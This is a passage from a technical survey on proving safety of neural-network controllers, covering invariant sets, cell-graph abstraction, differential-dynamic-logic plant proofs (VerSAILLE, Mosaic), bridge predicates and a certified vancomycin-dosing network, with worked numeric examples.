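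A large error can be harmless, as with Fabiani and Goulart's test. An approximation of a different predictive controller for the same converter, one without a tube, differed from the original by up to 0.24. Schwan and colleagues still proved the approximation stable near the target by checking directly that the predictive controller's planning cost falls at every step. But the inner approximation they computed for the stable region was very small, whereas the tube method covers all states from which the original controller can plan.

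Like Fabiani and Goulart's MILP, both methods have to encode the original controller as well as the network. In the experiments, solution times grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Learned plants with a free input

In a related problem, the network predicts how the plant moves instead of controlling it, and the control input is free. The predecessor of S then contains every state from which at least one admissible input leads into S, and the iteration approaches the maximal control-invariant set.

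Vincent and Schwager computed such a set for a learned pendulum whose motor can provide only about half the torque needed to hold it horizontal. They combined RPM with MPT3, a toolbox for piecewise-linear systems. The iteration ended after 61 steps and ten hours, with a set of 958 polyhedra in three separate parts. The pendulum may not pass its lowest position. In the middle part, the motor can stop the pendulum from swinging all the way down, but in the outer two it can only keep the pendulum to one side of the lowest position. Any single convex set containing all three parts would also include states outside the invariant set.

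Boxes take less computation than exact polyhedra. In *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, Li and colleagues start with the boxes that make up the safe region. They keep a box if a single input moves all of it into the current set. A MILP searches for this input while computing bounds on each neuron. If the MILP finds none, the algorithm splits the box and discards any pieces that still fail at the smallest permitted size.

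The smallest box size replaces the tolerance ε. There are only finitely many ways to combine these boxes, so the iteration must end, and a non-empty result is control-invariant. In the running example, with boxes 0.2 wide, the predecessor iteration from [−6, 6] ends after seven rounds at [−4.4, 4.4]. But the number of boxes and the worst-case computation time both grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

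Ye and colleagues avoid the MILP by testing finitely many inputs for each box. They bound the next state from that box by another box whose edges depend linearly on the input u. As u changes, whether this second box fits into the current set can change only when one of its edges crosses an edge of that set. These crossings divide the possible inputs into finitely many regions, so the algorithm needs to test only one input from each.

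Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, and the current set is [−5, 5]. From the box [3, 4], the next state lies in [3.6 + u, 4.8 + u], which is inside the current set when u ≤ 0.2. For example, u = −0.4 gives [3.2, 4.4], which fits, but u = 0.6 gives [4.2, 5.4], which extends past 5. The box passes because it needs only one input that keeps the next state in the current set.

A second computation finds boxes that no input can keep safe. It excludes a box if every input leads out of the permitted region or into boxes it has already excluded. Each box is then known to be inside the maximal control-invariant set, known to be outside it, or undecided. In both of Ye and colleagues' examples, using smaller boxes reduced the undecided part of the state space.

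The first example is a small learned model of a car keeping to its lane. Computing the inner set took 0.22 to 3.81 seconds, depending on the box size and the steering range. The second example is a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons that approximates an agent moving through a turbulent flow. The times below are for a graphics processor.

| Smallest boxes along each side | Time for the inner set |
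|---|---|
| 1,024 | 79.5 s |
| 2,048 | 245.1 s |
| 4,096 | 2,056.3 s |

Both examples have only two state variables. A grid with 1,024 boxes per side has about a million boxes in two dimensions and a trillion in four, although the algorithm splits only the boxes that fail.

The sets apply to the learned models, and Ye and colleagues leave disturbances and model errors to future work. Judging by its mean squared error, the flow model's predicted velocities are typically off by about 0.02, while the agent's own input can reach 0.5 in each direction. A proof for the real flow would need a bound on the largest error.

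### What these sets say about a given controller

As the train example showed, a control-invariant set does not certify a given network controller, because the network may choose unsuitable inputs.

The maximal control-invariant set is still useful as an upper limit, because it contains every safe invariant set that any controller with admissible inputs can have. In the running example, the best possible controller also achieves [−4.5, 4.5], so retraining could not enlarge the network's maximal set. A network that never pushed harder than 0.6 would reach at most [−2.5, 2.5], and retraining could enlarge that set. If some initial states lie outside the maximal control-invariant set, no controller can keep them safe, so engineers need a stronger motor or a smaller X₀. Showing that a state lies outside requires an outer bound on the set, such as the inner boxes of Ye and colleagues together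 with the undecided ones. Leaving out disturbances can make the upper limit too large, but it remains valid for the model.

The inner set can serve as a safety filter. The filter checks whether the network's control input would keep the next state in the set and, if not, substitutes one that does. Suppose the state in the running example is 4.4 and a faulty network outputs u = 0. The next state would be at least 5.18, outside the maximal set, so the filter applies u = −1 instead, and the next state is at most 4.38. Li and colleagues store a suitable input for each box, and these stored inputs can also act as a backup if the main controller fails. They also use the set as a constraint in predictive control, so that the controller can always find another safe plan.

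With a filter, the safety proof covers the network and filter together and holds for any network, even an untrained one. The filter must run at every step, and the invariant set must account for disturbances and errors in the measured state.

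## Dividing the state space into cells and analysing a graph

Engineers can also build an invariant set by dividing the relevant states into cells, usually boxes, that they fix in advance. They then work out which cells the loop can move to from each one. This gives a finite graph, and searching it can prove safety for unlimited time. Li et al. and Ye et al. use boxes in a similar way to find control-invariant sets, but in the method described here a given network chooses the input.

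### From cells to a graph

Let N non-overlapping cells cover a region of the state space. Each cell is a node of the graph, and one extra node stands for all states outside the region. For each cell c, the tool uses a method such as bound propagation to compute a set F̂(c) that contains the image F(c). It draws an edge from c to every cell that F̂(c) touches, and to the outside node if F̂(c) extends beyond the region. A cell counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The outside node also counts as unsafe, because the graph does not model what happens there.

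Every real trajectory follows a path in this graph. If x_t lies in cell c and x_{t+1} in cell c′, then x_{t+1} lies in F(c), and therefore in F̂(c). So F̂(c) touches c′, and the graph has an edge from c to c′. The same argument applies at every step, so the loop is safe for unlimited time if no path leads from a cell containing an initial state to an unsafe node.

*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) calls this property behavioural inclusion. The graph may also contain paths that no trajectory follows, so a path to an unsafe cell does not establish whether the controller is safe.

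### Searching forwards and backwards

Forward closure starts with all cells that contain an initial state. It repeatedly adds every cell that an edge reaches from the current collection, until there is nothing left to add. This takes at most N rounds, because each round except the last adds at least one cell. If the final collection includes no unsafe node, the union of its cells is a safe invariant set, because it contains X₀ and no edge leads out of the collection.

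Backward removal removes the unsafe nodes, then repeatedly removes every cell with an edge to a removed node until no such cell remains. The remaining cells form a safe invariant set, which may be empty. No larger union of cells can be proved safe and invariant with the same graph, because every removed cell has a path to an unsafe node.

Forward closure needs only the images of the cells it reaches, which saves work when X₀ is small. Backward removal needs the image of every cell, but it finds all the starting cells that can be proved safe using the graph.

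In the running example, the region is [−5, 5], divided into ten cells of width 1. A state on the border between two cells belongs to the one nearer zero. The table lists the cells on the positive side, and those on the negative side mirror them.

| Cell | Image | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | [3.7, 5.1] | [3, 4], [4, 5] and outside |
| [3, 4] | [2.5, 3.9] | [2, 3] and [3, 4] |
| [2, 3] | [1.3, 2.7] | [1, 2] and [2, 3] |
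| [1, 2] | [0.1, 1.5] | [0, 1] and [1, 2] |
| [0, 1] | [−0.1, 0.3] | [−1, 0] and [0, 1] |

Backward removal deletes [4, 5] and [−5, −4], because the loop may leave the region from those cells. No other cell has an edge to either, so the search ends with the invariant set [−4, 4].

Forward closure from X₀ = [3, 3.5] starts with the cell [3, 4], adds one cell per round and stops at [−1, 4]. With exact reach sets, the containment test never succeeded from the same X₀. The cell method avoids this problem by rounding every set outward to cell borders, much like widening.

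With cells of width 0.5, the analysis removes only [4.5, 5] and its mirror image, leaving [−4.5, 4.5], the true maximal set. The cell [4, 4.5] stays because its image, [3.7, 4.5], reaches 4.5 but does not cross it. This works because a cell border happens to lie exactly at 4.5 and the arithmetic is exact. A tool that rounds its bounds outward would draw an edge from [4, 4.5] to [4.5, 5] and return [−4, 4].

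Smaller cells do not always give a larger set. Cells of width 0.5 give [−4.5, 4.5], but cells of width 0.2 give only [−4.4, 4.4] because they have no border at 4.5. Splitting existing cells avoids this problem if the bounds never get looser on a smaller cell, since every piece of a surviving cell then also survives. Engineers can also split only the cells that dropped out. Starting from cells of width 1, halving [4, 5] and [−5, −4] gives [−4.5, 4.5] with 12 cells, while a uniform grid of width 0.5 needs 20.

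### Paths that no trajectory follows

The cell [3, 4] has an edge to itself because some of its states stay in it for another step. The graph therefore contains a path that stays in [3, 4] forever, but no trajectory does. Even under the worst disturbance, a state that starts at 4 moves to 3.9, then 3.78, then 3.64, and leaves the cell at the seventh step.

This does not affect the safety proof, because a path that stays in a safe cell never reaches an unsafe one. But it prevents a proof that the state eventually reaches [−1, 1], because that requires showing that every path gets there. Cells of width 0.1 remove the loops between 1 and 4, because the state then moves to a lower cell at every step. Engineers can also keep the larger cells and prove separately that the state falls by at least 0.1 per step in that range.

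Another remedy is to let each node record several consecutive cells. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) gives an example in which sequences of two observations still allow behaviours that the real system lacks, while sequences of three remove them. But longer sequences require more nodes. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer cite a result that, for chaotic systems, the number of nodes grows exponentially with sequence length.

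Loose bounds on a cell's image create spurious edges, which can make a safety proof fail. Suppose the tool bounds the running example with interval arithmetic and cells of width 1. For the cell [3, 4], it computes an image of [1.5, 4.9], although the true image ends at 3.9. This adds an edge to [4, 5], so the tool removes [3, 4] too. The same error then removes [2, 3], [1, 2] and [0, 1] in turn, until no cells are left. Cells of width 0.5 leave [−2, 2], and cells of width 0.1 leave [−4, 4]. With loose bounds, engineers may need ten times as many cells to get the same set.

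### The number of cells

As with the boxes for control-invariant sets, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that dividing each of n axes into κ intervals gives κⁿ cells.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove that dividing the state space more cleverly cannot avoid exponential growth if the graph has to reach a given accuracy over a finite horizon. They measure accuracy by how far paths in the graph can stray from the real trajectory, averaged over starting states. A safety proof may need much less accuracy than this, since paths can stray widely without reaching an unsafe cell.

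One of their own examples needs only a few cells. If a Lyapunov function V falls by a fixed percentage at every step, its level sets divide the state space into nested shells, and the number of shells does not depend on the number of state variables. Every edge in the graph leads inwards, except for the innermost cell's edge to itself, so the graph also proves that the system reaches the innermost cell. But engineers have to find V first, and each set V(x) ≤ ρ is then already invariant, so the graph adds little to the safety proof.

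### Robots that steer by laser

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) introduced this approach for robots that navigate by laser and have ReLU controllers. The robot moves among straight-edged obstacles while facing in a fixed direction. Its scanner measures the distance to the nearest wall along beams at fixed angles, and the network uses these distances to steer.

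As the robot moves, a measurement changes linearly while its beam hits the same wall, then follows a different linear function once the beam passes a corner. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the room along lines drawn from every corner, opposite to each beam direction. Within each region, every measurement is a linear function of position plus a constant. A room with 12 corners and a scanner with 298 beams gave 142,487 regions, which took 87 seconds to compute. The tool also divides the other state variables, such as speed, into equal intervals.

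The tool starts with an edge between every two cells and deletes those that a solver proves impossible. The solver alternates between choosing which neurons are active and checking the choice by convex optimization. To save time, the tool first tests whether a cell can reach any cell in a larger group. If it can't, the tool deletes all the edges from that cell to the group at once. The tool also works out in advance which combinations of active neurons can occur in each region. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations could occur in one region.

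This preparation reduced the time for checking edges from 16 seconds to 0.1 seconds for a network with 22 neurons in two layers. Without it, most of the larger networks exceeded the one-hour limit. But for a network with 62 neurons in three layers, the preparation itself took 3.5 hours for a single region.

Backward removal then deletes all cells from which the robot might hit an obstacle. Sun and colleagues prove that every trajectory from the remaining cells avoids the obstacles at every sampling instant, but not necessarily between instants. They do not claim to find the largest safe set. Their experiments time the separate parts of the method but do not report a final safe set for any robot, so it is unclear how much of a room the method can prove safe.

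In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) later used cells to train controllers that are safe from the start. They also divide the possible controllers into groups and work out which groups could lead from each cell to an obstacle. During training, they adjust the network's weights so that the network stays within a safe group in every cell.

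### Aircraft collision avoidance

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied forward search to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The networks replace tables that take up too much memory on board. For VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, the networks reduce storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. However, they agree with the table only 94.9 per cent of the time, so the table's safety record does not show that the networks are safe.

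The state of VerticalCAS includes the difference in altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are horizontally close. The other aircraft flies level. Julian and Kochenderfer use 653,600 cells, which are narrowest where the difference in altitude is small. A network verifier took 5.5 hours of processor time to determine which of the nine pieces of advice can occur in each cell. The analysis assumes that any advice found for a cell can occur anywhere in it.

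The search starts 40 seconds before the aircraft are horizontally close. At each step, it adds cells at the highest and lowest altitudes, because another aircraft may appear there. When the countdown reaches zero, it stays there, since the two aircraft may continue side by side. After another 29 seconds, the set of reachable cells stops changing. Because the set contains no collision risk, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation, this proves safety for unlimited time.

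Their algorithm replaces the set at each step, whereas forward closure adds to it. The sets could therefore cycle without settling, but they settled in all the experiments that stayed safe.

The result depends on how closely pilots follow the advice. The proof holds if their acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but fails at 6. It also fails if pilots may react up to three seconds late, because the network can then keep reversing its advice. Adding a rule that prevents a second reversal fixes this.

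The proof for HorizontalCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right, used 74.1 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time. The search converged 115 seconds after the countdown ended, with the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. But this proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot turns at exactly the expected rate. Relaxing these assumptions slightly made the proof fail. When the networks were retrained to give warnings more readily, the proof held for turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

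The HorizontalCAS proof also relies on the other aircraft being slower, at 185 feet per second compared with 200. When both flew at the same speed, the proof failed because errors in the bounds let the other aircraft come closer in the graph than it could in reality. Position errors of up to 5 per cent also made the proof fail, and they made the network analysis about 100 times slower.

### Controllers that act continuously

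More frequent control usually improves a controller's performance, but it can make a cell graph less useful. At a high control frequency, the state moves only a small fraction of a cell per step. If it crosses a border, the analysis treats every point in the next cell as possible, so a path in the graph can cross a whole cell at every step.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measure this effect on a taxiing aircraft like the one Vincent and Schwager analysed. A network replaces the camera, and the two state variables are again sideways position and heading. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide each variable into 128 intervals and use backward removal to find the cells from which the aircraft stays on the runway.

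| Control updates per second | Share of cells that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous, with the new method | 84% |

The method treats the controller as acting continuously, but draws edges only for longer time steps. In each cell, it replaces the network with a linear function plus an error interval. CORA, a standard reachability tool, then computes where the aircraft can go during one time step.

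The aircraft may leave the cell during that step, so the linear function has to be accurate over a region larger than the cell. The method estimates this region from simulations and enlarges it by a safety factor. It then checks whether all the cells the aircraft can pass through lie inside the region. If some do not, it enlarges the region and repeats the calculation.

The 84 per cent figure is not yet proven. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to verify the error intervals with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but for about 80 per cent of the cells the tools could neither confirm nor refute them. Most of the α,β-CROWN queries timed out, even with a 12-hour limit. The tools also found a few counterexamples, with errors about 5 per cent larger than the intervals allowed. Widening the intervals by 10 per cent reduced the share of cells that passed only from 84 to 83 per cent, but did not settle whether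 the intervals are correct.

### Controllers with one output per cell

In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) avoid having to bound the network's output. Before training, they insert a layer that passes on only which cell the state is in. The network then gives the same output throughout each cell, so their tool, BBReach, finds it by running the network once per cell. This works for networks of any type and size. In one of their examples, an older tool's error in bounding an ordinary network grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47 in a single step.

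The trained controllers earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks. But the method cannot verify an existing network that lacks this layer, and the tool still has to bound the plant's motion.

A single output per cell also makes a controller easier to repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* does this with ReachECO, which builds on BBReach. When the forward analysis reaches a possible violation, ReachECO looks for a different output for the cell just before it. If no permitted output is safe, it goes back another step and looks for a change there that keeps the loop safe for one step longer. A solver then chooses one output for each affected cell so that all the changes are compatible, and the forward analysis resumes from the earliest affected step.

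ReachECO proves safety for unlimited time if a new set of boxes lies inside the previous one. This happened within 200 steps for all five cruise-control agents in the experiments. Before ReachECO repaired them, the agents caused collisions in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs, and afterwards in none. Repair and verification took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the set of unsafe states and could change outputs only to full braking. But the problem has two state variables and allows braking at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so it is much easier than stopping a real car.

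The other two experiments did not prove safety for unlimited time. For a docking spacecraft with four state variables, the analysis ran for more than 850 steps, until every set had entered the docking zone. It certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. The largest repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

For a car that has to pass two obstacles, ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The original controller had caused no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, so these changes may have corrected either rare failures or errors in the bounds.

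In both problems, the analysis discards all states that have safely reached the goal. The proofs therefore cover the whole approach, however many steps it takes, but not what happens afterwards. To extend them to unlimited time, engineers would have to prove that the spacecraft or car then enters a safe invariant set.

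## Proving the invariant on the plant and checking the network against it

Cell graphs, like most earlier methods, analyse the network and the plant together. Engineers can instead first prove that any controller that obeys a certain rule keeps the plant in a set S, then use a network verifier to prove that the given network obeys the rule at every state in S. Together, the two proofs show that S is invariant for the closed loop. This approach needs no reach sets, and the verifier does not have to follow the plant's motion. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* (2026) describes the same division, with specialised solvers for the network and an interactive theorem prover for the plant.

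In the running example, let S = [−4, 4]. The next state, 1.2x + u + w, stays in S under every permitted disturbance exactly when

−3.9 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 3.9 − 1.2x.

This rule holds for any controller. At x = 0 it allows every input from −3.9 to 3.9, but at x = 4 the input must be −0.9 or lower. The verifier only has to prove that the network's output stays between the rule's lower and upper limits everywhere in S. The network passes with a margin of 0.1, since its output at x = 4 is −1.

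For a plant this simple, the rule is the one-step check rearranged. Separating the proof about the plant from the check on the network is more useful for plants that move continuously, because a person can often prove facts about their motion that a reachability tool could only approximate.

### From a control envelope to a question about the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed this approach into a general method called VerSAILLE. The plant proof uses differential dynamic logic, which describes the controller and the plant as a program. The program can contain differential equations and free choices. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α, and α* means that α repeats any number of times. A safety theorem then has the form

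initial condition → [(controller; plant)*] safe.

The safety claim covers unlimited time because the control loop can repeat any number of times. Engineers prove the claim by induction in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic.

The controller in this theorem is a control envelope, which may choose any action that meets stated conditions. For example, suppose a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and v the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative when the rear car is catching up. Full braking raises v at a rate B, and the controller acts at least once every T seconds. Braking until the speeds match uses up v²/(2B) of the gap, so the invariant is

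p > 0 and 2Bp > v².

(The paper prints ≥ instead of >, but a car exactly at that limit would brake until the gap was zero.) Full braking keeps v² − 2Bp constant, so the envelope always permits it. Holding the current speed is allowed only if

2B(p + Tv) > v²,

which means that the car will still have room to brake after another T seconds. A longer condition covers all other accelerations.

The experiments use B = 100 and T = 0.1. If the gap is 5 and shrinks at a rate of 25, braking needs a gap of 3.125, so the state is in the invariant. But holding the speed for another 0.1 seconds would reduce the gap to 2.5, which is less than braking needs, so the envelope does not permit it.

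The existing tool ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula specifying which actions are allowed in each state. The network verifier then searches the invariant for a state in which the network's action violates this formula. If it proves that no such state exists, the network takes only actions the envelope allows, so the safety theorem also holds for the network. This includes the motion between control decisions and irregular intervals of up to T seconds between them, because the plant proof already covers both.

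### Handling polynomial constraints

The cruise-control rule contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, arranged in a standard form. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore developed Mosaic, which works in three steps:

1. It encloses each polynomial constraint between piecewise-linear ones.
2. It divides the network's inputs into regions in which the same input constraints apply, and combines all the unsafe outputs for a region into one linear query. This saves the verifier from analysing the same region many times.
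3. It passes the queries to an existing verifier, nnenum. If nnenum finds a counterexample, Mosaic extends it to the surrounding region in which the ReLU network is affine. The logic solver Z3 then determines whether any state in that region violates the original polynomial rule.

The last step removes false alarms caused by the linear approximation. For ReLU networks, a completed run therefore either proves that the network obeys the rule within the chosen input ranges or finds a real violation. For one collision-avoidance network, the rule's logical structure allowed up to 39 trillion combinations of constraints, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries. Computation can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the largest networks tested had 270.

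### Cruise control and aircraft

Mosaic's implementation, N3V, checked cruise-control networks with 128 and 256 neurons in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. The larger network broke the rule for about 3 per cent of its inputs. One violation led to a crash. It was near the state in the example above, with a gap of 5 shrinking at a rate of 25. After two rounds of extra training that often started from such states, violations remained only for gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over.

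Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer ran four reachability tools on 0.009 per cent of the state space. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. N3V took 124 seconds to check the retrained network over the whole state space. However, N3V started from a finished plant proof, while the reachability tools had to analyse the plant as well.

The main test was VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system that Julian and Kochenderfer analysed with cells. The rule came from an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe. The analysis covers encounters with an aircraft in level flight and leaves out the advice "clear of conflict".

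| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
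| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb, but the network now advises a descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft are dangerously close. For the "do not climb" advisory, the linear approximation alone produced false alarms, and only the exact check in Mosaic's last step completed the proof.

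These results differ from Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof, probably in part because their search followed only the states that can arise under the networks' advice, while VerSAILLE checks every state in the invariant. The two analyses also make different assumptions about how pilots respond.

### Networks that only looked safe in simulation

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship did not crash in 30,000 simulated time steps, but N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space within 4.1 hours. These actions are dangerous only under particular sequences of gusts, which random wind rarely produces.

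*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* reports a similar result for a car on a highway, where the car in front may brake or accelerate at any time. The first network violated the rule in 14,917 regions. The researchers then trained a smaller network, with 32 neurons, in traffic where emergency braking was more common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but N3V still found 11,059 regions with violations. Simulations that started in these regions, with the front car braking hard, produced 8,713 crashes.

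In 40 of those crashes, even emergency braking by the rear car would not have prevented a collision, because the simulator moved the cars in coarse time steps. The plant proof rules out such collisions. With finer steps they disappeared, but the network's own crashes nearly always remained.

### Computing the rule from the network

Zhou and Tripakis also separate the network from the plant, but their algorithm works out the rule automatically. They call it a bridge predicate. It is a condition B(x, u) on a state and an input, and it has to satisfy two requirements:

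- If x is in S and u = π(x), then B(x, u) holds.
- If B(x, u) holds, then every possible next state is in S.

Together these requirements imply that S is invariant. A suitable bridge B exists whenever S is invariant, because B can describe the network exactly. But an exact B would make the second requirement as hard to check as the whole loop, so the aim is to find a simpler one.

To build B, the algorithm splits S into boxes as described earlier. B holds if x lies in one of the boxes and u lies within the output range that the network verifier guarantees for that box. B automatically satisfies the first requirement, and Z3 checks the second.

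In the running example with S = [−4, 4], a single output range for the whole set is too loose, because it combines u = 1 with x = 4, as interval arithmetic did earlier. Halving S is not enough, since the output on [0, 4] can be 0 and the next state could be 4.9. After another round of halving, and with exact output ranges, the bridge is

- u = −1 for x in [2, 4],
- −1 ≤ u ≤ 0 for x in [0, 2],

and the mirror image for negative x. The next state is then at most 3.9 from the upper box and 2.5 from the lower one, so the check succeeds.

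The table compares this algorithm with giving Z3 the network and plant together, for the networks that steer an object across a plane. In the last two columns, each movement can randomly be up to 50 per cent shorter than commanded.

| Neurons per layer (two layers) | Whole loop | With a bridge | Whole loop, random movement | With a bridge, random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.73 s | 40 s | 0.83 s |
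| 48 | 410 s | 0.52 s | 3,002 s | 0.42 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.42 s | Over 1 h | 0.46 s |
| 1,024 | Over 1 h | 1.94 s | Over 1 h | 5.23 s |

Z3's running time rises steeply with network size, while the algorithm's depends mostly on how many boxes it has to split. The comparison uses Z3 because the network verifiers of the time could not express a next state such as x + 0.1u, which adds the network's input x to a multiple of its output u. α,β-CROWN can now treat the plant as extra layers of the network, so a direct check would probably do much better.

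The user must give the algorithm a candidate set, and Zhou and Tripakis leave the search for candidates to future work. The user does not have to write a proof about the plant, but Z3 must be able to reason about the plant's equations for a single step. This is easy for an object that moves in a straight line at each step, and much harder for a plant described by non-linear differential equations.

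### A certified drug-dosing controller

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) carried out both parts of the proof for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Every 12 hours, it computes a dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

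The plant is a simple model of the body as a single volume. After a dose D, the concentration it adds at time t is proportional to

D(e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t)) / (k_a − k_e),

where k_a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and k_e the rate at which it eliminates it. This curve rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as κD, where κ depends only on the patient.

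The invariant is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe. If the current concentration is c and the network's dose is f(c), the rule is

c + κf(c) ≤ C_safe for every c between 0 and C_safe.

The rule is linear in c and f(c), so an ordinary network verifier can check it without Mosaic. Sirman and colleagues checked it with the verifier Marabou and proved in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant, that the rule is sufficient. The proof is by induction on the number of doses and assumes that each dose reaches its peak before the next is given. The concentration from earlier doses is then already falling when the patient receives a new one, so it stays at or below c. The new dose adds at most κf(c), so the total stays within the limit.

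A language called Vehicle translates a single specification into both the queries for Marabou and the assumptions for Rocq, which prevents mismatches between the two. But Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom without checking it, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the result. The theorem in Rocq also covers all patients in the model, whereas Marabou checks the network for one patient's constants at a time.

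The printed theorem also has a gap. It adds up only the doses the network has given and leaves out any drug in the blood at the start. This should be easy to repair, because that amount can only fall.

The proof covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no vancomycin would also pass. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

### Who supplies the plant proof

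VerSAILLE requires a plant proof before anyone can check a network. For aircraft and cars, engineers can often adapt published proofs. For a new plant, they have to find an invariant and a rule, then guide a theorem prover through the argument. KeYmaera X checks the main highway proof in about 15 seconds, but writing such a proof can take an expert days.

Software can now do some of this work. *CESAR* computes rules automatically, such as how far from the end of the track a train may still accelerate. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X and revise them after each failure. GPT-5 proved all five test problems, including a nuclear cooling system that had taken a human expert three days. Each problem was limited to eight runs and 24 dollars of model use. KeYmaera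 X's built-in automation solved none of them. GPT-5 also helped produce verified rules for four of the problems. KeYmaera X checks every step, so GPT-5's mistakes cannot lead to a false theorem as long as KeYmaera X is correct.

The result still depends on the model of the plant. In the highway simulator's default settings, for example, the action "brake" lowers the car's target speed. If the car is driving at 10 metres per second and its target is 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The plant proof assumes that braking slows the car down, so it does not apply to those settings. VerSAILLE also assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert address this by treating rounding errors as disturbances.

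### Strict rules and reusable proofs

A safe network can fail the check if the rule is stricter than safety requires. In the running example, suppose the plant proof uses the rule that |x| must never grow while it is between 0.5 and 4. A controller that leaves the motor off while |x| is below 3 and pushes back at full power otherwise keeps the state within [−4, 4], since the state reaches at most 3.7 with the motor off and 3.9 with it on. But it breaks the rule at x = 2, where the next state can be 2.5. This controller, which also uses less energy, would pass a direct one-step check of [−4, 4].

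Technical limitations can also make a rule stricter. Marabou could not handle one type of inequality in the vancomycin rule, so Sirman and colleagues added a requirement that the dose be practically zero whenever the concentration is above 99 per cent of the limit. The original rule allows small doses there.

The highway tests give some idea of how often violations are dangerous. Assuming one simulation per region, about 79 per cent of the second network's violations led to a crash when the front car braked hard, compared with 24 per cent of the first network's. The other violations may still be dangerous in different traffic, since the rule has to cover the worst the front car can do.

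Engineers can still use a network that fails the check if they add a safety filter that applies the same rule. When the front car braked hard, adding a filter cut the first highway network's crashes from 996 in 1,000 runs to zero.

The main argument for accepting a stricter rule is that engineers can reuse it. The plant proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid after retraining, and they only have to rerun the network check. Rerunning it took about two minutes for the retrained cruise-control network. The highway proof also leaves quantities such as braking power and reaction time as symbols, so a car with different brakes needs new numbers in the rule but no new proof.

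A bridge fits the particular network, so it can accept behaviour that a general rule would forbid, but the algorithm has to rebuild it after every change to the weights. Rebuilding took seconds in the two-variable tests, so reusing a plant proof would have saved little time there. Reuse is worth more when the plant proof takes days and the network changes often. If the network is final and only narrowly breaks the rule, a direct check or a bridge is better, provided the tools can handle the plant.

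## Following reach sets into a certified terminal region

The one-step check, the cell graphs and the plant proofs all need an invariant set that contains every initial state. If the system starts far from its target, that set also has to cover the states it passes through on the way. Engineers can instead split the proof in two, using forward reachability for the approach and an invariant set, called the terminal region, for all later times. The terminal region can be small because it only has to contain the states the system can be in when the approach ends.

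### The combination theorem

Let T be an invariant set that contains no unsafe state. Suppose a tool computes sets X₀, X₁, …, X_N, where each X_t contains the true reach set R_t. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state and X_N ⊆ T, the loop is safe for unlimited time from X₀.

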